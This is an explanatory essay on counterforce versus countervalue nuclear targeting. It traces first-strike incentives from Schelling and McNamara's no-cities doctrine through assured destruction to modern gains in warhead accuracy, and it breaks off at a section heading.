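# Counterforce and countervalue nuclear targeting, and whether AI threatens the second strike

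## The two kinds of target and the incentive to strike first

Nuclear targeting is the choice of what a state's nuclear weapons would hit in a war. Strategists distinguish two kinds. Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and their command system. Typical targets are missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and the bunkers from which officers pass on launch orders. Countervalue targeting aims at what an enemy society values, chiefly its cities and industry. The distinction became widely known in 1962, when US defense secretary Robert McNamara proposed sparing cities even in a nuclear war, and strategists have argued over it ever since.

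A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on this ability, since a government that expects ruinous retaliation has little reason to attack. A disarming first strike is meant to destroy enough of an enemy's nuclear weapons to make retaliation impossible or at least tolerable. A less ambitious aim is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can do in a nuclear war by destroying its weapons, intercepting them or sheltering people.

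### How nuclear weapons survive an attack

A silo, the underground launch tube of a land-based missile, is hardened with reinforced concrete and a heavy door, so a warhead has to explode very close by to wreck the missile inside. But the silo cannot move, and its position is known. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, is flimsy by comparison and survives by moving and hiding, so an enemy who saw it an hour ago may no longer know where it is. Missile submarines hide in the open ocean but are easy targets in port. Bombers are fragile and their main bases are well known, so air forces disperse them over many airfields and keep some ready to take off at short notice. For part of the Cold War, the United States kept some of its B-52s in the air around the clock.

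Cities have none of these options. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that nobody can hide Chicago or keep it ten miles off the ground, and that this changes what counts as a good defense. An air defense with an even chance of saving Chicago from one very large bomb is discouraging. A defense that reliably saved a large fraction of the bomber force might be more than enough, because the surviving bombers would be certain to inflict more damage than the attacker could accept. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving an attack.

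### Why the labels blur

Counterforce and countervalue targets are hard to separate in practice because airfields, ports and command posts are often in or near cities. Benjamin Jamison (2022), in *The Counterforce Continuum and Tailored Targeting*, a US Air Force staff-college paper, argues that for this reason a Cold War attack on Soviet forces would have looked to Moscow just like an attack on Soviet cities. On this account, a government that detected incoming missiles today would also struggle to tell which kind of attack it faced, and might well assume that its cities were the target.

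Putting silos in empty country does not solve the problem, because of fallout. To destroy a silo, an attacker detonates a warhead at or near ground level. The fireball sucks up soil, mixes it with radioactive debris and lifts it miles high, and the wind spreads it. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton used archived weather data to simulate an attack on each day of 2021, with an 800-kiloton explosion at each of 450 American silos. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* (2023) reports an average of 1.4 million deaths, but differences in the weather alone made the toll 340,000 for an attack on July 1 and 4.6 million for one on December 2.

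Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, ran a similar calculation for 270 silos that China was building near Yumen, Hami and Ordos, with two 300-kiloton warheads on each. They estimated average deaths in China at 4.6 million if people took shelter and about 18 million if they did not. On the worst day of the year, nearly 14 million would die even with sheltering. The Ordos silos, about 700 km west of Beijing and often upwind of it, accounted for 70% of the deaths. The true figures could be much higher or lower. Different assumptions about the warheads would multiply the fission yield, and therefore the fallout, by 0.3 to 2.4, and newer fuzes that let a warhead destroy a silo from just above the ground would roughly halve the fallout. The estimates also omit everyone who would die later, because the model counts only acute radiation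 sickness.

Aiming at weapons kills fewer people than aiming at cities, at least in attacks of equal size. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, compared hypothetical 100-megaton attacks on different American targets. Using a model based on blast pressure, they estimated 14 million deaths from an attack on city centers and 3 million from one on strategic nuclear targets. Allowing for very large fires raised the estimates to 23–56 million and 6–19 million, depending on how far the fires reached. But comparing attacks of equal size makes counterforce look less deadly than it would be, because 100 megatons, though enough to ruin cities, is far too little to disarm a superpower. For a major counterforce attack, the same researchers assumed almost 3,000 warheads on more than 1,200 targets.

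### Humane targets and dangerous incentives

Counterforce would probably be the more humane policy in a war that had already started, but it makes a crisis before the war more dangerous. Missiles have to be hit before they are launched, so a side that plans to attack them has a reason to strike first. An attack on cities leaves the victim's missiles and submarines intact, so launching it first makes nobody safer. Schelling concluded that a weapon that can only hurt people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, is "profoundly defensive" because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. He compared the balance of terror to the old custom of exchanging hostages, with whole populations as the hostages.

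He also applied this reasoning to submarines. Navies have to look for ways to detect them, he wrote, but should perhaps hope that there are none to find, even for their own use, because an enemy confident that its own submarines are safe has one less reason to strike early.

A state can want a counterforce capability without intending to strike first. If it has already been attacked, it may want to destroy the missiles its enemy held back. It may also have allies to protect. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that the American promise to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces was far harder to keep if Washington accepted mutual vulnerability. Jamison wants planners to separate counterforce from first strikes altogether, and describes a range of counterforce attacks from a single low-yield explosion to a massive disarming attack. Schelling conceded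 that most reasonably well-protected weapons could serve for either a first strike or retaliation. These are reasonable accounts of what the owner intends, but the enemy can count only the owner's accurate warheads, and has to plan for the possibility that a crisis will change the owner's intentions.

### The first-strike rule

The temptation can be put in numbers. Suppose a leader in a crisis must either strike now or wait. Striking first brings a loss *F*, from whatever retaliation gets through. Waiting costs nothing if the enemy stays quiet, and brings a larger loss *S* if the enemy attacks first, which happens with probability *p*. The expected loss from waiting is then *p* × *S*, and striking first minimizes expected loss when

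*p* > *F* ÷ *S*.

Suppose *F* is 80 and *S* is 100, in any unit of damage. The leader does better to wait unless the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 80%. If the same leader acquires better counterforce weapons, which destroy enough of the enemy's missiles to cut *F* to 20, the threshold drops to 20%. A leader who sees a 25% chance of attack now does better to strike first, even though the enemy is no more hostile than before and war is still worse than peace.

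In a footnote, Schelling gives a more general rule, which is to attack when the odds of an enemy attack exceed the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. In the first example, the loss from a mistaken attack is 80 and the loss from a mistaken wait is 100 minus 80, or 20. The critical odds are therefore four to one, a probability of 80%, as before.

First-strike stability exists when neither side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, measured it for the RAND Corporation, a US defense think tank, by comparing how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited. They found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They also found that merely cutting the number of weapons does little for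 stability and may damage it, because the types of weapon and how each side bases them matter more than the totals.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The rule takes *p* as given. But the enemy may attack partly because it fears that the other side is about to. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which became a chapter of Schelling's book, examines this fear. In its example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. Yet each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on.

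In Schelling's first model, such fears do not multiply without limit. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each also has a fixed probability, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by accident. If both probabilities are 0.2, the two sides take this risk into account and choose not to attack. If either probability exceeds 0.5, both attack. Fear does not gradually build into war, because when two rational players can see that the basic risk does not justify attacking, neither has reason to expect the other to attack out of fear.

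The spiral appears once fear changes the probability of shooting. Fear makes a nervous householder more likely to shoot, and it does the same to a government with an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake bombers for seagulls or seagulls for bombers, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will retaliate on weaker evidence, which makes war by false alarm more likely. Its enemy sees the added danger and does the same. Suppose each side responds to a one-point rise in the other's probability of attack by raising its own by half a point. An initial rise of one point then grows to one and a third points. If each side matches the other's rise in full, the process never settles. In the symmetrical version of the model, both sides would be better off with no warning systems at all, though neither could easily trust the other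 to keep an agreement to give them up.

Launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack and before the warheads land, carries this risk. The US Air Force keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes because they might not survive if it waited. Defenders of the silos reply that their sheer number discourages attack. In 1978 General Lew Allen, then the air force chief of staff, called them "a great sponge" for Soviet warheads. Philippe objects in Scientific American that the Cold War produced several false alarms, and that a launch in response to one would almost certainly bring a real attack. The silos can make a deliberate attack less attractive even as keeping them on alert makes an accidental war more likely.

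The simple rule also leaves out the harm that waiting usually does to a state that is losing a conventional war or expects its enemy to grow stronger. If waiting caused a loss of 10 even when no attack came, the 80% threshold would fall only to about 78%, but the 20% threshold would fall to 11%. The rule also omits leaders' other options, such as getting bombers into the air, negotiating or backing down. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage, and concluded that this advantage is only one of several interacting factors.

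Gavin also objects, more fundamentally, that Schelling and his colleagues took their picture of war from Pearl Harbor and July 1914, and misread both. American demands on Japan had made war very likely well before December 1941, and most historians now see 1914 as the result of deliberate political choices. Attacks unconnected to any political quarrel are extremely rare. That is a good reason not to treat *p* as a property of the hardware, but the rule still applies when politics has already raised *p*. Gavin himself gives an example from the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Schelling advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should signal resolve and raise the risk rather than destroy tactical targets. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other six and the first then twelve, somebody would decide that the point was to "use the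 advantages for a first strike".

### Why disarming an enemy is hard

How low the threshold can go depends on how many weapons a first strike would miss, and even a highly effective strike would probably miss some, which favors the defender. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average ten survive, enough to strike ten cities with one weapon each. The chance that none survives is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. For an even chance of destroying all 200, the attacker needs about a 99.65% chance of destroying each one.

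| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.65% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of missiles an attacker needs grows faster than the arsenal it is attacking. In Schelling's example, a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker must fire about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to that level, about 800 for a force of 400, and about 2,400 for a force of 800. In this example, which Schelling calls "greatly simplified," a higher cap on missiles is more stabilizing. This fits the later warning from Kent and colleagues about cutting numbers alone.

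These sums assume that each weapon's fate is independent of the others', which would be false if the weapons shared a weakness. In an extreme case, all 200 weapons depend on one command link, and the attacker has a 95% chance of cutting it before any of them can fire. The average number left usable is still ten, but the chance of disabling all 200 rises from 1 in 28,500 to 95%. A new method of tracking mobile launchers could have a similar effect if it worked against all of them at once, which is much of the reason some analysts worry about AI. A shared weakness can also help the defender, since an error common to all the attacker's missiles might spare most of the targets.

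A shared weakness of this kind appeared when hurricane winds immobilized an extremely large portion of the B-36 bombers, then the main American retaliatory force. Schelling tells the story as a caution against letting foreign inspectors watch too closely. An enemy who knows only that such things happen can do little about it, but one who learns of a specific case as it happens may have a few days in which to attack safely.

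## McNamara's no-cities doctrine and the turn to assured destruction, 1961 to 1967

McNamara inherited a war plan that hardly distinguished between counterforce and countervalue targets. SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, joined the nuclear forces of every American command in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Officers briefed President Kennedy on it in September 1961, and the briefing survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners had cut a list of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, many so close together that 1,060 aim points covered them all. With at least 14 hours to prepare, the United States could launch 2,244 aircraft and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

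The plan combined military and urban-industrial targets because an earlier study had found shortcomings in attacking either kind alone. A president could use it in retaliation or as a pre-emptive strike, and its 14 options differed mainly in how long the forces had to get ready. He could also order commanders not to attack cities directly, but the briefers warned that this carried "certain grave risks" because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and nobody could rework it quickly once the order had gone out. *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (Burr, 2007) reports that the plan's destructiveness appalled McNamara. The radiation would have exceeded limits that the Joint Chiefs themselves had set.

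### Neither minimum deterrence nor a full first strike

McNamara proposed an alternative in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House that same September. After a Soviet attack, American forces should first strike Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear installations, to limit the damage from weapons the Soviets had not yet used. Meanwhile, a protected reserve would remain able to destroy Soviet cities "in a controlled and deliberate way."

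McNamara placed this policy between two extremes. Under "minimum deterrence," the United States could destroy Soviet urban society in retaliation but could not attack Soviet forces. He rejected this because deterrence might fail, or war might start by accident, and the ability to hit military targets would then save lives and help end the war. He also thought minimum deterrence would weaken the American promise to protect allies.

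The other extreme was a "full first strike capability", with forces so large and effective that a surprise attack would leave the Soviets unable to do severe damage in return. McNamara judged this almost certainly infeasible. The United States had no prospect of destroying missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack, or enough of a large force of dispersed, hardened missiles. The Soviets could defeat the attempt at relatively low cost, and they would probably also find it intolerable and respond with an arms race. The expense would also take money from conventional forces in Europe and elsewhere.

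The memorandum's estimates show how quickly hardening defeated counterforce. They are for a US retaliatory strike in 1967, after a well-planned Soviet surprise attack. The table gives the median case for McNamara's recommended force and for the larger force the services wanted, which would have cost about $10 billion more over five years.

| Soviet target | Destroyed by McNamara's force | Destroyed by the services' force |
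|---|---|---|
| Urban-industrial floor space | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% |
| Unhardened sites for intercontinental missiles | 82% | 97% |
| Hardened sites for intercontinental missiles | 7% | 25% |

The figure for hardened sites ranged from 1% under pessimistic assumptions to 54% under optimistic ones. McNamara had no evidence yet that the Soviets were hardening their missiles, but he thought it was their logical next step. Bombers were the better reason for striking back at military targets, because they could do more damage to the United States than any other part of the Soviet force and were the easiest part to destroy.

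McNamara had heard a similar warning in his first week in office, before he made counterforce the centerpiece of his strategy. Pentagon analysts told him that counterforce alone was not a "high confidence measure" for avoiding unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the briefing.

### The offer to spare cities

McNamara presented that strategy to NATO ministers in a secret speech in Athens on May 5, 1962. A later digest of his views, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), quotes him telling them that aiming only at cities, or at a mixture of civil and military targets, had "serious limitations" for both deterring a war and fighting one. The existing American plan aimed at such a mixture.

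McNamara gave the public version on June 16, 1962, at the University of Michigan's commencement in Ann Arbor. Some reprints date the speech June 9 or July 9, but Storch and Steinberger (1962), writing in the student newspaper that month, confirm the 16th. In *"No Cities" Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara* (1962), he said that the main military objective in a nuclear war should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population." He said the alliance was strong enough to do this and still keep a reserve that could destroy Soviet society. He argued that this gave an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities."

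McNamara's argument depended on the reserve, which would keep Soviet cities hostage, in Schelling's sense, after the war had begun. Soviet leaders would have a reason to hold back as long as Moscow and Leningrad were still standing and American submarines could still destroy them. If the United States had already destroyed both cities, Soviet leaders would have little left to lose by destroying New York. McNamara thought Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, was especially suited to the reserve because it could survive for a long time and did not have to be fired early.

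Such a bargain required one government to control all the alliance's weapons, since a French attack on Moscow would have ended it. McNamara called for a centrally controlled campaign and dismissed small national forces as "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent." He warned that such a force "would be inviting a preemptive first strike against it" if a major enemy thought it was likely to be used independently, and that using it against a great power's cities would amount to suicide.

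The argument applied the logic of vulnerable weapons fairly, but it was poor diplomacy. Control over nuclear weapons was already a dominant theme in the alliance that spring, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017). Britain had its own nuclear force and France was building one, and both governments were outraged at what they saw as an attempt to end their independence. Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power* (1993), finds that he began backing away from the policy almost as soon as he announced it.

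### What restraint was worth

In February 1962, the Pentagon had estimated how many people the policy might save. The estimate is in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), which the US National Archives holds among McNamara's papers and released in 1993. These are the summary's figures for a Soviet first strike.

| What the Soviets attack | American deaths | West European deaths |
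|---|---|---|
| Military targets and cities | 75 million | 115 million |
| Military targets, with groundbursts | 56 million | 85 million |
| Military targets, with airbursts over soft ones | 25 million | 15 million |

McNamara's offer to spare cities could save 50 million Americans and 100 million West Europeans, but only if the Soviets accepted it and exploded their weapons high enough to avoid heavy fallout. If they used groundbursts, the number of Americans saved fell to 19 million.

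In the same document's cases where both sides attacked only military targets, American commanders held the newest Polaris missiles in reserve to bargain over an end to the war. The attacks would already have killed between 10 and 33 million Soviet citizens, depending on the warning and the height of the bursts. Firing the reserved missiles at cities would kill another 30 to 35 million.

These figures also give a threshold for the first-strike rule, equal to the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck. If the Soviets struck both military targets and cities first, 75 million Americans would die. If the United States struck first without warning and the Soviets retaliated against the same mix of targets, 38 million Americans would die, making the threshold 38 ÷ 75, or about 51%. If the Soviets had enough warning to get more of their weapons away, 62 million would die and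 the threshold would rise to 83%.

| Soviet retaliation after an American first strike | American deaths | Threshold, counting Americans | Threshold, counting West Europeans too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets and cities, no warning | 38 million | 51% | 41% |
| Military targets and cities, usable warning | 62 million | 83% | 69% |
| Cities only, no warning | 62 million | 83% | 58% |
| Cities only, usable warning | 85 million | never worthwhile | 97% |

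In the like-for-like comparison, surprise reduced American deaths by 24 million, a strong reason to strike early if the United States was going to strike at all. Concern for allies added to the temptation. But a Soviet government that had just lost most of its missiles would have had little reason to fire the rest at empty American silos, so the rows for retaliation against cities alone may be more realistic. In the worst of these, striking first would kill more Americans than waiting for the Soviets to strike.

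A working no-cities bargain would have further reduced the temptation to strike first. An American president who expected a Soviet first strike to spare cities and use airbursts would risk 25 million deaths by waiting. Even the most favorable American first strike would risk 38 million if the Soviet Union then hit back at cities as well as forces.

All these totals are probably too low. They are based on the assumption that about 80% of Americans and Soviets have at least improvised protection from fallout. According to the table's notes, deaths would be 50% to 80% higher without it.

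### Why the doctrine did not last

The bargain needed Soviet cooperation, and McNamara never got it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff digest, written four years later, states that no Soviet response was known. It also doubted that Soviet weapons could destroy American bases without seriously damaging urban areas, or that Washington could tell an attack on bases from an attack on cities. Moscow also lacked the forces for such a war. In 1961 McNamara had estimated that it had only 25 to 50 operational launchers for intercontinental missiles. With so few weapons, most of them vulnerable, it could hardly plan to hold back a large share while the Americans tried to destroy the rest.

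The policy also looked to the Soviets like preparation for a first strike, since the best time to hit missiles is before launch. McNamara answered in January 1964, telling Congress that the Soviets probably would not fire everything in one salvo, leaving time to hit the rest. But his own military advisers sustained the suspicion. In November 1962 the Joint Chiefs agreed with him that a full first-strike capability was out of reach, but told him that a lesser one was "both feasible and desirable," according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their memorandum. They meant an attack that would leave the United States and its allies with "a relative power advantage," and they thought the option essential for convincing NATO that Washington would defend Europe.

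Soviet generals interviewed after the Cold War recalled consistently fearing an American first strike in a crisis and wanting a pre-emptive option of their own. Burr notes that American war plans did consistently include such an option. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack therefore existed in practice as well as in theory.

McNamara's most immediate difficulty with counterforce was at home, because it set no limit on how many weapons to buy. Every new Soviet missile was another target. For 1967 the services wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in fixed silos, while he wanted 900. The larger force would destroy more Soviet missiles, so McNamara needed some other standard for deciding how many were enough.

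In an oral history recorded in 1986, McNamara said he had never believed in counterforce "per se." The 1961 memorandum partly supports this, since it presents attacks on Soviet forces as a way to limit damage and end a war, and dismisses the idea of disarming the Soviet Union. But he was speaking more than two decades later, and the same memorandum puts those attacks first in an American response. He also explained counterforce to all of NATO, so he evidently believed in it to some degree.

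### Damage limitation and its price

The idea survived as a program called damage limiting, which combined attacks on Soviet weapons with missile interceptors, air defenses and fallout shelters. This combination left open how much each contributed to saving American lives. McNamara objected to a large version because of what strategists call the cost-exchange ratio. If the enemy can restore the damage for no more than the defender spent to reduce it, the defender has gained very little.

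McNamara worked through two examples in his 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Posture A would provide a limited missile defense of 25 cities, better defenses against bombers and more shelters, for $10.3 billion beyond existing programs. Posture B would defend 52 cities heavily, for $19.8 billion. He assumed the Soviets could restore their ability to retaliate against A with 200 large mobile missiles, at a ten-year cost of about $10 billion, and against B with 650 missiles costing about $20 billion.

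These figures put the exchange at roughly one to one, which is less lopsided than some of McNamara's public statements suggest. He claimed that the Soviets could respond for "substantially less," and in February 1966 he gave Congress an estimate of 10% to 20% less. An even exchange was still enough to defeat the program if the Soviets chose to match it. McNamara thought they almost surely would, but that was a judgment about Soviet politics, which the calculation does not prove.

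The expected Soviet response would also have made counterforce harder. Washington would have spent $10 billion and faced 200 additional missiles that were mobile and concealed. McNamara saw some consolation in that these relatively invulnerable missiles would restore the Soviets' ability to retaliate without fully restoring their ability to strike first.

Other estimates supported the same conclusion. *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, a 1963 internal critique in the State Department's published records, summarizes a Pentagon calculation for 1969 in which the United States has 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion worth of defenses. The Soviets could still kill 30 million Americans, even if they built no more than Washington already expected. In a case chosen to be favorable, raising the Minuteman force from 950 to 1,200 would reduce American deaths from 84.5 million to 81 million.

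Shelters were the cheapest measure, and McNamara repeatedly argued that they should come before missile defenses, but Congress would not pay for the program he wanted. By 1966 only 35% of Americans had a shelter space that cut radiation to a fortieth of the level outside. That was far below the 80% in the 1962 table, although the 80% was for improvised protection, a less strict standard.

### How much destruction was enough

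Assured destruction gave McNamara a limit on the size of the nuclear force, which counterforce lacked. He defined it in 1966 as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. American planners therefore had to estimate what would survive a Soviet first strike, subtract the missiles that would fail and the warheads that defenses would stop, and calculate the damage the rest could do. If that damage exceeded a fixed level under pessimistic assumptions, the force was large enough.

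In 1965 McNamara defined the damage required for assured destruction as killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By early 1968 he had lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. He also expressed this requirement in weapons, telling senators in February 1966 that the ability to explode 400 one-megaton warheads over Soviet cities would be a "completely adequate deterrent" to a deliberate attack.

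The 1963 critique's estimates for 1969 show that cities to target would run out faster than missiles. The estimates vary the number of Minuteman missiles and keep the other American forces constant.

| Minuteman missiles | Soviet population killed, expected case | Soviet population killed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 17% |
| 600 | 59% | 18% |
| 950 | 68% | 25% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 30% |
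| 1,400 | 73% | 33% |

Even without Minuteman, the other forces would be expected to kill almost half the Soviet population. The last 200 of the 1,400 Minuteman missiles would raise that share by two percentage points. A planner targeting cities could therefore settle for far fewer than 1,400, although one targeting silos would want more.

But the standard did not determine the number of missiles as neatly as it seemed to. The critique pointed out that the pessimistic case required six separate things to go wrong, and that even if each was as likely as not, the chance of all six was 1 in 64. With small changes of emphasis, the same argument could justify 950 missiles instead of 1,200. The author suspected that McNamara had settled on the smallest force the services would accept. McNamara's later standard of a quarter to a third of the population matches the pessimistic results for forces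 of 950 to 1,400 missiles, which may not be a coincidence.

McNamara's justification for the missile force changed more than the number of missiles he planned. He justified the force by controlled counterforce in 1961, damage limitation in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. The planned total of land- and sea-based missiles went from 1,987 to 2,163 and then back down to 1,972.

Assured destruction also changed how McNamara regarded Soviet silos. In 1961 they had been an obstacle to American strategy. In 1966 he told Congress that a less vulnerable Soviet force was not necessarily to America's disadvantage, because it put "less pressure on them to carry out a preemptive strike" in a crisis. It also reduced the pressure on Washington to strike first. McNamara estimated that a Soviet attack on forces and cities in 1971 would kill 30% to 45% of Americans, and that 28% would die if the United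 States struck first. Under the first-strike rule, these estimates put the threshold for striking first between 62% and 93%, compared with 51% for the successful surprise attack in the 1962 table.

### The war plans kept their military targets

Assured destruction was a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, not where to aim them. In the 1963 calculations, the surviving American force with 1,200 Minuteman missiles covered 215 urban-industrial targets and more than 1,000 others, including 649 that planners classed as high-urgency, such as missile launchers and bomber bases.

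SIOP-63, the operational plan that took effect on August 1, 1962, and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis, gave the president more ways to withhold parts of the attack but no option for a small nuclear war. Burr concludes that the options fell short of what Kennedy and McNamara thought they needed, and that the massive overkill remained. When the Joint Chiefs wrote guidance for the following year's plan, they called their changes "minor in nature" and further departures "neither necessary nor desirable," according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the two plans. SIOP-63 shaped American war planning into the mid-1970s, when the Nixon administration revived the search for limited options.

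McNamara's public language shifted from targeting forces to targeting cities, but the actual targets still included both, so Soviet planners could not safely rely on what he said. In a 1966 memorandum, he wrote that the Soviets seemed to view American forces "as we do theirs, as a potential first strike threat," and were putting their new missiles in dispersed silos as a result. In the same memorandum he recommended putting several warheads, each able to hit a separate target, on 400 Minuteman missiles and on the new Poseidon submarine missile. He wanted them mainly as insurance against Soviet missile defenses, but a missile with several accurate warheads can also threaten several silos.

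## Accuracy and sensors revive counterforce, 1974 to 2021

Under assured destruction, a president had few nuclear options short of all-out war. In 1970 President Nixon asked Congress whether a president under nuclear attack should have no choice but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians, knowing that the mass killing of Americans would follow. In January 1974 his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, announced that planners would prepare a range of limited attacks, mainly on military targets, and hold back most of the American force so that Moscow still had something to lose. The press called this the Schlesinger doctrine, and it entered the war plan in 1976. Schlesinger said he did not want a disarming first strike, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev denounced the doctrine as a threat to Soviet forces.

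President Carter went further in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59). It put more emphasis on targeting Soviet military forces, command posts and leaders, and required planners to be ready to design new attacks during a war. It also kept some nuclear forces in reserve for later use against other targets. Carter's officials wanted Soviet leaders to conclude that they could not win a nuclear war at any level of fighting.

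### Why accuracy matters more than explosive power

Neither policy could make a missile hit a silo. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius is the distance within which an explosion destroys a given target. If warheads scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, then

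kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²).

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is 50% by definition. For a lethal radius of 200 meters, the chances are as follows.

| CEP | Lethal radius ÷ CEP | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|
| 400 meters | 0.5 | 16% |
| 200 meters | 1 | 50% |
| 100 meters | 2 | 94% |

Improving a warhead's accuracy is more effective than increasing its yield. The lethal radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so doubling the radius takes about eight times the yield. Halving the CEP (the median miss distance) has the same effect on the kill probability.

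The formula also leaves out missiles that never arrive, so analysts multiply the result by the missile's reliability. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, used calculations of this kind to compare American missiles in 1985 and 2017. Better guidance reportedly cut the CEP of the land-based Minuteman III from 183 to 120 meters. The missile's chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch rose from about 54% to 74%. The formula reproduces both figures if the lethal radius is about 233 meters and 80% of missiles work. After the improvement, most remaining failures came from unreliable missiles rather than poor aim.

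The change at sea was larger. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying such a silo. By 2017 the W88, the more powerful of the two main submarine warheads, had an 80% chance. McNamara had valued submarine missiles as a reserve for destroying cities, but they could now also attack silos, and they could do so from close range, giving the enemy less warning.

### From one silo to two hundred

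An 80% chance is still far too low for a disarming strike. Firing more warheads at each silo used to risk fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next. Warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's immediate effects. But within six to eight seconds of a burst near the ground, debris forms a dust cloud that can destroy later warheads for about 20 minutes. Firing more than two warheads at each silo therefore added little.

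Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely solved this problem. If the first warhead hits, the silo is destroyed and the cloud no longer matters. If the missile breaks down on the way, there is usually no explosion near the silo to create a cloud. The cloud protects the silo only when the first warhead explodes nearby without destroying it, and such near misses have become rare.

Two other improvements help the attacker. Crews can quickly assign a failed missile's target to a spare. A newer fuze measures whether a warhead will land short or long, then changes the height of the explosion to bring it closer to the target. The fuze made hundreds of the less powerful W76 submarine warheads useful against silos. The modeled results for an attack on 200 silos follow.

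| Attack | Silos expected to survive |
|---|---|
| Two 1985 Minuteman III warheads per silo | 42 |
| Two W88s per silo, with spares replacing missiles that fail early | 0 |
| Three W88s per silo, without replacement | 0 |
| Two W76s per silo, with the newer fuze | 1 |

The zeros are averages that assume 90% reliability. With three warheads per silo and no misses, each silo has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. Across 200 silos, that leaves an 18% chance that at least one survives, even if failures are independent. CEP describes how widely warheads scatter, but a systematic bias could shift the whole pattern away from the target. Leitenberg (2026) lists bias among the constraints on counterforce, along with reliability, fratricide and launch on warning.

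The model's most serious omission is probably launch on warning, which would leave the attacker destroying empty silos. Lieber and Press state that they exclude it, along with bad intelligence and the skill of the attacking crews. They offer their numbers as evidence of a trend rather than a forecast of a particular war. The numbers are convincing evidence that, as a trend, silos no longer offer much protection to a government that intends to wait out an attack.

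### Counterforce with few deaths

Accuracy also affects how many people an attack on weapons would kill. A small warhead exploding well above the ground produces little fallout, but it must be delivered very accurately to destroy a hardened target. The largest weapon that can destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, while exploding high enough to limit fallout, is only 0.35 kilotons. For a mobile launcher's shelter built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch, the limit is 50 kilotons.

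Lieber and Press modeled two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea, each with a better than 95% chance of destroying any given site. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air would kill about as many people as a conventional operation, provided the sites were outside cities. The low-yield attack would need a CEP of about 10 to 15 meters, which they thought the B61-12, a guided bomb, could probably achieve.

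The five sites were invented because the real locations are secret, and aircraft would have to carry the bombs to them, so the scenario does not show that the United States could disarm North Korea with few deaths. It does undermine the assumption that a nuclear attack on hardened weapons must spread lethal fallout over a wide area. A leader who expects few deaths has one less reason for restraint and may find a first strike more tempting.

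### Arms cuts and the replies

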